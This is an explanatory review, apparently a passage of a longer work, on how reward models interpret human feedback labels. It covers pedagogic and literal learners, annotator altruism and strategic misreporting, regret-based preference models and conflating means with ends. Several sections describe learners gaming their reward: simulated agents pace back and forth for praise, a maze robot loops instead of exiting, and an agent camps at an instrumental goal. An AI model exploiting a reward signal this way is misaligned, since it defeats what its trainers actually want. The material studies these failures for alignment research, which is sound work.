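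In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants trained algorithms that actually learned from their feedback. Some algorithms treated the feedback as reward to maximise, while others used Bayes' rule to infer what behaviour the teacher wanted. All of them learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise instead of entering the house. Algorithms better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. The main results were the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog. A related study, *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that sends a clear message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that leaves them worse off.

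These results are strong evidence against treating praise as a quantity to maximise. They are weaker evidence that people tailor feedback to what a particular learner will infer. Participants could see that the reward maximisers were exploiting their praise, yet they did not reduce their praise more for those learners than for the others. Many people seem to signal what they want without working out how the learner will interpret the signal.

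### Why a literal reading is more robust

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or a pedagogic human for a literal one. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn from a human whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on it to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is not allowed, both kinds of human stay on the pavement.

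Suppose the robot starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The table shows the average squared error in the robot's belief for each combination.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
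|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a teacher and worst with a literal human. Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking, allowing for ties, holds in every game where the human and robot share a payoff. Let U be that payoff and H₀ the literal human. The literal robot, R₀, is the best response to H₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does, and the pedagogic robot, R₁, is the best response to H₁. Then

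U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because no robot does better with the pedagogic human than R₁ does, and the last because no robot does better with the literal human than R₀ does. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human is at least as good as the literal human at working with R₀. The proof requires only that the human's teaching does no harm when the robot is literal, so the teacher need not be perfectly rational.

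The result makes sense because the teacher designs her lesson for a literal learner, so a robot that takes the lesson literally still benefits from it, though it may miss some of the meaning. But a pedagogic robot facing a literal human reads messages into choices that she made for other reasons.

### A test with human teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths that people had taken in the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to identify the correct combination of safe and dangerous colours from eight options. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did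 better.

One possible reason is that some people didn't teach when asked to. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unknown ways, which reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

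They tried giving the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's paths much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They show how this can happen with a small example, which fits the two-goal case above. Suppose three people are heading for X and six for Y, and in each group two thirds take the unique path and one third the shared path. A model with exactly these frequencies predicts the paths best. Another model wrongly has people heading for Y take the shared path two thirds of the time, which makes the nine paths only a quarter as probable. Yet if the robot starts by treating X and Y as equally likely, the wrong model gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate one.

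The wrong model does better here because its error compensates for a mistake in the prior. Y is twice as common as X in this group, and the wrong model makes the robot lean towards Y whenever it sees the shared path. If the robot starts with the right prior, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the wrong one 0.128. Milli and Dragan's example shows that a designer cannot choose a feedback model by its predictions alone, but not that an accurate feedback model is harmful when the rest of the learner's assumptions are right.

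### When assuming a teacher can still pay

The theorem compares a literal robot facing a teacher with a pedagogic robot facing a literal human, so the two cases differ in the human as well as the robot. A designer can choose only the robot, so the theorem does not imply that the literal robot is always the better choice. That depends on how many people teach and how much error each kind of mismatch adds. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot reduces the error by 0.056 with a teacher and increases it by 0.083 with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than 60% of people teach. In another game, the reduction could be much larger than the increase, which would lower the threshold.

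This argument needs a model of teaching that is good enough to help the learner, and in Milli and Dragan's data the pedagogic robot showed no benefit. A learner might do better by working out how each person is teaching. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tried this with language in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They asked 99 people to advise imaginary tourists who were picking mushrooms. For each tourist, a participant could give an instruction, such as picking a particular mushroom, or describe how good or bad a feature such as spots was. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist had only one choice to make, and descriptions when the tourist would later have to choose alone.

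The kind of advice was therefore a clue to what the speaker was trying to achieve. A learner that inferred both the speaker's planning horizon and her reward function earned an average future reward of 0.94, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for two learners that assumed a fixed horizon and 0.79 for a literal learner. However, the literal learner was a weak baseline. It followed an instruction if the named mushroom was available and otherwise chose at random, so it inferred nothing about the speaker's values from instructions, and most of the improvement came from instructions. Milli and Dragan's literal robot, by contrast, did infer rewards from what people did. Letting their pedagogic robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not improve its accuracy.

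Designers can also benefit from people's teaching without building a pedagogic learner. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, which may mean keeping them simple. The annotator who exaggerated her preference for confident answers did so because she expected the system to take her labels literally. A literal reading overstates her preference but still gives her the behaviour she wanted if she correctly predicted how the system would respond to her labels; otherwise, her exaggeration could make the chatbot more confident than she wanted.

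She is also in a worse position to judge than the people in these experiments, who were helping an identified learner with a simple task. An annotator who compares chatbot answers may never see how the system changes in response, and training usually combines her labels with many other people's. A choice between two answers also offers no clue like the difference between an instruction and a description, so her 70 choices would look the same whether she was exaggerating a weak preference or reporting a stronger one.

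## The label as a judgement on behalf of others

The annotator may also have set her own taste aside. Suppose she prefers hedged answers but believes that most of the chatbot's users want confident ones, so she picks the confident answer 70 times. Her labels are altruistic, meaning that they reflect what she thinks is good for others rather than what she wants herself. Unlike a teacher, she isn't trying to steer the learner.

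A feedback model can represent this with a weight w, between 0 and 1, for how far she judges on other people's behalf:

gap behind her label = (1 − w) × her own gap + w × her estimate of the users' gap

When w is 0, this is the ordinary noisy choice. When w is 1, her own gap drops out of the formula, so no number of labels will reveal it. For values in between, many combinations of w, her own gap and her estimate of the users' gap fit the same choices. For example, the inferred gap of 0.85 in favour of the confident answer could come from a w of 0.5, a gap of −1 in her own taste and an estimate of 2.7 for the users. In that case, a personal assistant that learned 0.85 would give her the opposite of what she likes, though a public chatbot might do well with it if she is right about the users.

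### Whose good a comparison is about

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a glowing review of a café he has never visited. Answer A is a charming review. Answer B declines and offers to help him write about somewhere he has been. An annotator who enjoys good writing might pick A for herself, and A also gives the user what he asked for. A developer worried about its reputation might prefer B, as might anyone who relies on reviews to choose a café. The annotator's label does not show which of these people she had in mind.

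Some instructions make clear whether annotators should judge by their own preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, told annotators to decide using their own judgement and their "own preference". *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback on artificial agents, instead asked them which of two video clips was more helpful for achieving the agent's goal, as given in a task description.

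Other instructions leave open whose judgement the label should express. OpenAI asked the annotators of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that an annotator with these instructions will be unsure whether to apply company policy, her own understanding of the words or the community's. Different annotators will then answer different questions, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why they so often disagree.

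### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne describes three models of what annotators' judgements are for. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a chat room, and their selection process counted against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

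In the evidence model, a label is testimony that the designers would be irrational to ignore. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Coyne places a 2022 project by the AI developer Anthropic under this model. The project's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

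In the authority model, the designers have a reason to follow the labels because of who gave them. A representative group of annotators acts as a small legislature and can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone annotator lacks this authority. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer consents.

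| Role of the label | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers' labels or between annotators | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | A majority verdict is usually enough |
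| Evidence of a community's view | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be unable to produce this?" | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that one joke is more offensive than another. Designers who are using annotators to extend their own judgement can treat the other 40 labels as mistakes. If the question had a factual answer, and each annotator independently had a 60% chance of getting it right, the majority verdict of 101 annotators would be correct about 98% of the time. But if the designers want to know the community's view, they need the 60–40 split, which a majority verdict would discard. The Bradley–Terry formula converts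 the 60% into a gap of 0.41 between the jokes' scores in both cases, and would give the same gap if one hesitant person had compared the jokes 100 times and chosen the first 60 times.

Some of these roles conflict. A developer cannot select annotators because they agree with it and then claim that they decided independently on the public's behalf. Coyne warns that such a claim would also appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto people who had no real say. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, can bind us because juries tend to find the truth and also because their members are chosen at random.

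*AlpacaFarm* shows how hard it can be to separate the roles. The instructions asked for personal preferences, but its researchers compared each annotator's choices with those of GPT-4, a language model, and singled out one person who agreed with it only about half the time. The low agreement could reflect carelessness or unusual tastes, which the instructions had invited annotators to follow. The reliability scores that other methods compute from disagreement have the same ambiguity.

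Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. In the running example, every pair differs in both accuracy and tone. Accuracy is a factual matter, so the developer would ask people able to check the answers. Coyne regards tone as largely the developer's own business, so the developer would use extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. Asking these questions separately would show the developer whether annotators preferred the confident answers despite their errors or because they hadn't noticed the errors. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of whose judgement to use.

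Coyne classifies projects mainly by how their papers describe and justify their methods, which is evidence of what the designers intended, but annotators may have had something quite different in mind. They can label by personal taste when the company wants them to apply its policy, or guess at the policy when it wants their own preferences.

### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

The idea that one person can hold both kinds of preference is older than RLHF. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished personal preferences from moral ones, which he also called ethical preferences, in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but most people give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight.

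Harsanyi's example is a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he would be a badly paid official under socialism. That is a personal preference. To form a moral preference, he would have to choose between the two systems as if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in society. A rational person in that situation would maximise expected utility, which for a society of n people is

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

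Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the people in each position, and W is the value of the whole arrangement. Utility plays the same role as reward. Harsanyi also derived a weighted sum of utilities from weaker assumptions. He assumed that individuals and the moral judge choose consistently under risk, and that the judge prefers A to B if at least one person does and nobody prefers B. Treating everyone symmetrically then makes the weights equal.

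In both arguments, the judge forms a moral preference by combining personal preferences. A developer who collects labels and adds them up does the same calculation, which is a reason to worry if some of the labels already combine several people's preferences.

### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a developer must choose between two chatbot policies, X and Y, using reports from Ana, Ben and Cora. Ana would be better off by 4 under X than under Y, while Ben and Cora would each be worse off by 3. The net effect of choosing X over Y is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so Y has the higher total.

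Now suppose Ben and Cora are fond of Ana, and each adds half of her gain to their report.

| | Own gain from X over Y | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | +4 |
| Ben | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Cora | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |

X now wins by 2, although nobody's own gain or loss has changed. Ana's gain enters the total once through her own report and half through each of Ben's and Cora's, so it counts twice, while their losses count once. The total no longer meets Harsanyi's requirement of equal weights.

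Altruism does not always have this effect. If all three add half of everyone else's gains to their own, Ana reports +1 while Ben and Cora each report −2.5. The total is −4, so Y still wins. When everyone cares equally about everyone else, the total is multiplied by a positive number, here 2. Uneven concern causes the distortion because it gives extra weight only to the people others think about.

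Comparisons reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the three people label the pair many times and follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a β of 1, X wins 36% of the pooled labels when they all report their own gains and 51% when Ben and Cora include half of Ana's gain. With a β of 2, X wins only 41% of the altruistic labels, because the higher β makes labels more reliable and so more like votes, and two of the three people still prefer Y.

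The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a broader worry about such preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, according to *Preference*, a dictionary entry reproduced by BLTC Research. A utilitarian calculation should include my wish to be rich and another person's wish to be rich, but not my wish that he be poor, because everyone is supposed to count for one. An annotator who rejects a frank answer about wine because she thinks other adults shouldn't drink is expressing an external preference.

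Critics doubt that anyone can clearly separate personal preferences from external ones. An annotator who wants a chatbot to be polite may care about how it treats her, how it treats others and how it affects public manners. Harsanyi's essay excludes only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. But Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, reports that Harsanyi later excluded all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

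Ng thinks this goes too far. Ng distinguishes feeling happier because another person is happy from wanting another person to be happy even if it makes oneself less happy overall. To show that the second is possible, Ng imagines someone with two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first sends her to paradise and everyone else to hell, while the second gives her a slightly less perfect paradise and everyone else a pleasant life. She will forget the choice, so she cannot enjoy having been generous, yet most people would presumably still press the second button.

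Ng argues that a social calculation should include felt sympathy but leave out pure concern. If one of two people must die, and one has many relatives who would grieve, their suffering is an additional loss. Pure concern would be double counted, because the calculation already includes the welfare of the person it is about. In the café example, an annotator who would be upset by fake reviews has her own welfare at stake, whereas one who merely thinks them bad for other people does not, but both would pick B. To correct the double counting, a learner would need to know how much of each label came from concern, and for whom. The reports of +4, −1 and −1 don't show this, because they could equally have come from three people thinking only of themselves.

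### The case for learning impartial judgements

One could reply that a public system should learn impartial judgements, because most of the people it affects will never label anything. An adult who compares two explanations written for a seven-year-old should choose the one she thinks is better for the child, even if she would rather read the other. If developers filter out that judgement, they discard the useful part of the label.

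Harsanyi argues that people's personal preferences differ even when they have all the facts, but their moral preferences should tend to agree if they share the same beliefs about what each person wants and how to compare one person's gains with another's. If annotators were impartial, their disagreements would therefore point to mistaken beliefs that more information might correct. Adding up their judgements would also cause no distortion. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cora, each would report the average gain from X as −2/3, and Y would win unanimously.

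That argument requires everyone to be impartial. Suppose Ben and Cora each report −2/3 but Ana reports her own gain of 4. X then wins by about 2.7 even though it is worse overall, because Ben and Cora have understated their own losses to be fair while Ana has reported only her own interest. A developer who cannot tell which annotators are being impartial may do more harm by mixing the two kinds of report than by collecting either one alone.

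Impartial judgement also depends on knowing what other people want. Harsanyi says that we find out by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes and background, but warns that this easily goes wrong. For example, someone who hates seafood may underrate how much a fish lover enjoys a meal. He also holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them, once we correct for errors of fact and reasoning. So when a developer can ask the people affected, their personal preferences are better evidence than a stranger's guess, and the developer can add them up. The case for impartial labels is stronger when the annotators are few or unrepresentative, or when the people affected cannot answer for themselves.

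Even then, annotators may not manage to be impartial. Harsanyi describes the impartial attitude as one that people force on themselves at "possibly very rare" moments. Someone working through hundreds of comparisons seems unlikely to keep it up.

### Annotators who misreport to sway the result

Ana gained from the others' impartiality without saying anything false, and she could gain more by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who each have their own reward function and label as if they had a different one whenever this improves the final policy for them. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misrepresenting their reward function, whatever labels the others give.

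One of their examples has two annotators and two answers. The first annotator, Dan, cares only about brevity, and the second, Eve, only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are truthful, A is worth 0.5 to each, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 to Dan and 0 to Eve, so the system chooses A.

Dan can change the result by pretending to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity. Answer A then appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to him, so its total falls to 0.5, while B's stays at 0.75. The system switches to B. Dan's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Eve's falls from 0.5 to 0, and their combined reward falls from 1 to 0.75. Dan is exploiting the way the system compromises between his preferences and Eve's, whereas the teacher exaggerated to help the system learn.

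Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

With k annotators, any strictly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or a tenth with ten annotators, however much data it has. The proof treats policies as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. The form used here implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates. A rule that follows one voter can produce a very poor result when everyone else disagrees with her, and both of the fixed candidates may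 be nearly worthless.

The paper's remedy sacrifices a little strategyproofness for better policies. The algorithm estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, then takes the median weight instead of the average. Suppose three annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3 and the median is 2. If the last annotator claims a weight of 60, the average rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

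The most an annotator can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves this limit. The bound on the loss in average reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

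These guarantees also require that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Dan and Eve's case doesn't meet that condition, because the only way to get more brevity is to give up warmth. A median can also fail to reflect how strongly people feel. If Ana's gain from X were 9 instead of 4, X would be better by 3 in total, but the median of +9, −3 and −3 would still be −3, which favours Y.

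Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what annotators could gain by misreporting, but their proof doesn't show how many actually do. Someone hired for a few weeks to compare answers may never use the finished chatbot and has little reason to try to influence its style. A user who rates answers in a product she relies on has more at stake, as does a group that wants the system to favour its politics. But if the developer drops hired annotators who disagree with it too often, those who want to keep the job have a reason to report what they think the developer prefers, whatever the instructions ask for.

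### Asking about oneself or about others

A developer could try to control whose good annotators consider by changing the question. "Which do you prefer?" asks for personal preferences, "Which is better for the user?" asks for a judgement on someone else's behalf, and "Which would most people prefer?" asks for a prediction of other people's preferences. Coyne cites a large literature showing that small changes in wording can substantially alter survey answers, but says researchers still need to measure how much instructions affect annotators' judgements in RLHF.

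The most direct test would randomly assign each annotator to one of these three questions and give them all the same pairs. If the confident answer won 70% of the time under "Which would most people prefer?" but only 40% under "Which do you prefer?", the developer would know that the wording mattered and that the two sets of labels should not go into one reward model. If it won 70% under all three, the result would be harder to interpret, because the annotators might want for themselves what they want for others, or they might have ignored the wording and all answered the same question.

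## The label as a judgement of means and expected futures

The annotator may not value confidence for its own sake. Suppose she wants readers to solve their problems, values a solved problem at 4, and expects a confident answer to raise the chance of success by about 21 percentage points. She then expects the confident answer to be worth about 0.85 more than the hedged one, which produces the 70 confident choices. A learner that treats her labels as reports of what she values will infer that she values confidence itself. But if confident answers actually lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the hedged answer is worth 0.4 more by her own standards.

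Treating the label as a judgement of means is a proxy explanation, meaning that the label tracks something that usually goes along with value. The rater wants a solved problem for itself, so it is her terminal goal. She wants confidence for what it leads to, so it is an instrumental goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

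### Partial return and regret

Most research on this explanation comes from robotics and games, where annotators compare segments, short stretches of behaviour that often stop before the task ends. Christiano and colleagues' one- to two-second clips are an example. Their feedback model assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards inside each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available course. If actions have predictable results,

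regret = V(start) − (rewards inside the segment + V(end))

Here V is the total reward that the best course of action from a given situation would earn. Each model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the reward with either partial return or negative regret.

Suppose a delivery robot is in a position where the best course is worth 10. In segment 1 it drives towards the customer and earns nothing yet. In segment 2 it picks up a coin worth 1 but turns into a street where it can earn at most 2 more.

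| | Reward inside the segment | Best future it leaves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 |
| Segment 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 − (1 + 2) = 7 |

An annotator who compares partial return picks segment 2 in 73% of comparisons, while one who compares regret picks segment 1 in 99.9%. If the annotator compares regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner will treat her labels as evidence that driving towards the customer is itself rewarding.

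Partial return and regret also differ when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so buying one loses 1 on average. A segment where someone buys a winning ticket has a partial return of 98. When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the expected result of each action, so buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the experimenter asks.

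The two models agree when both segments start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. V(start) is then the same for both and V(end) is zero, so only the rewards inside the segments can differ. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if the task ends with the answer, but if the task includes what the reader does next, the annotator's forecast of that affects her label.

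### Comparisons of a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants first learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each step, depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks also affected the reward. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

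Regret predicted these choices better than partial return, with an average log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). Neither predicted individual choices well, since the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's prospects, which partial return cannot explain.

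The choice of model mattered less for the learned behaviour when data was plentiful. Both models always produced near-optimal driving when trained on about 180 comparisons or more, but with about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than a van moving at random.

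The researchers had taught participants the rewards, so participants could work out roughly what each position was worth. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes annotators can estimate how good each action is compared with the best one. It proposes a model between the two, which accounts for future rewards but may require less knowledge of how the environment works.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes would not. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning w and losing 10, and declining it earns 0. Someone who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so her labels never show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who compares regret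 prefers gambling if w is 11 and declining if w is 9, whichever way the gamble turned out. Random errors would make the partial-return labels more informative, because how often she errs depends on how far apart the returns are. The theorem is about how informative each kind of label would be, so it is not evidence that people give the more informative kind.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

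In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people compare segments by regret but the designer assumes they compare them by partial return. The learner fits a number to each action so that the sums over segments explain people's choices. If people compare regret, those numbers are advantages. An action's advantage is the total reward expected from taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus the total expected from taking the best action. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

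If the learner estimates the advantages exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm. No action scores above 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. Training can even be faster, because the system gets feedback on each action instead of only a reward at the end.

Estimation errors can do harm, however. Suppose a robot must leave a maze and receives a reward of −1 for every step. A step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot takes that step and then needs another to undo it. Walking back and forth scores −2 per round. But comparisons between equally long segments cannot determine a constant added to every step. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, the two steps score 1.5 and −0.5. The robot then gains 1 per round by walking back and forth, so it never leaves.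 The dogs that paced along the path for praise in Ho and colleagues' experiments exploited the same kind of loop.

If the numbers are too low instead, a system may end a task that it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned numbers as rewards with taking the action that has the highest number. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task should end. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0, reduced the error in the constant but did not remove it.

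Chatbot training largely avoids this problem because developers usually train a model to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, rather than to earn the highest total score over a conversation. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply may be good mostly because of what it leads to later. If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The computation is the same under both interpretations, which may help explain why RLHF works well with a feedback model that describes people poorly.

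### Beliefs about what the system can do

Regret compares a segment with the best possible course and assumes the system will act perfectly afterwards. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators judge by what they expect this system to do. Their belief-based model keeps the regret formula but calculates each action's advantage under the policy the annotator believes the system will follow after training.

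They illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a less capable car might drive off the edge while copying the route or after the segment ends. An annotator who overestimates the car's ability therefore prefers the cliff road and may train the car to crash, while one who underestimates it prefers the longer road and makes the car waste time.

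In a simpler version, a safe choice earns 0, and a risky choice leads to a second decision where the system wins or loses the same amount. The annotator should prefer the risky choice only if the system will win more than half the time. If the annotator assumes perfect play, which would always win, they will recommend the risky choice to any system.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should hold whatever beliefs about the system's behaviour would lead them to give the labels that produce the best policy training can achieve. If the system can learn any policy and gets unlimited error-free labels, annotators should assume it will behave perfectly. If it has a weak model, unreliable motors or few labels, they should usually judge by what it can achieve. Dandekar and colleagues use this ideal as a theoretical standard and don't propose calculating it.

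The harm from a wrong belief is also limited. If an annotator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in value, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. For an error of 1, the loss is at most 10 when γ is 0.9 and at most 100 when it is 0.99. If there are several errors, the limit depends on the largest. The proof assumes labels without noise and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation, which a language model does not do.

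In a simulation, agents crossed a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. Some agents moved at random a fixed share of the time, and simulated annotators made an assumption about that share that might be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves the annotator assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
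| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the other, which made 10% of its moves at random, assuming perfection worked better. Assuming perfection worsened the result by only 0.4 and 1.1 for the two clumsiest agents, while doubting a perfect agent worsened it by at least 4.4. These results support Dandekar and colleagues' claim that beliefs matter, but in this grid an unsure annotator would have done well to assume a perfect agent.

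Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's labels. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one video and stayed behind it in the other. Each group had 46 people after quality checks.

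People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would give the more cautious answers about 31 percentage points more often than the other would. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

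A crash video might make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their opinion of this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and used GPT-4 to rate the replies for safety concerns. People who had seen the crashes wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills. This supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car, although it could have affected both the comments and the choices by making danger more vivid.

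Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators examples of the system's current behaviour before they label, and updating the examples as training proceeds. The examples need to be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by hiding the system's failures.

### When a means becomes an end

Even an annotator who predicts the future perfectly can mislead the learner, if the learner treats the means she chose as something she wants for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues show that the result can be much worse than a system that merely takes the steps she would take.

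The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If the agent succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

Their diagrams set M to 20 and ε to 1/15. A full round then takes 17 steps on average, 15 waiting and one at each goal, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 1.12 per step, the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

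Now suppose the learned reward mixes the true reward with value, the future reward that a person expects from each state under the best policy, relative to the average:

learned reward = (1 − b) × true reward + b × value

Marklund and colleagues call the weight b the degree of conflation. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. With b at 0.15, the instrumental goal's learned reward is 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 16.8, or about 1.7, and the terminal goal's is about 19.8. Under the learned reward, completing rounds earns about 1.3 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns about 1.7, so the agent stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

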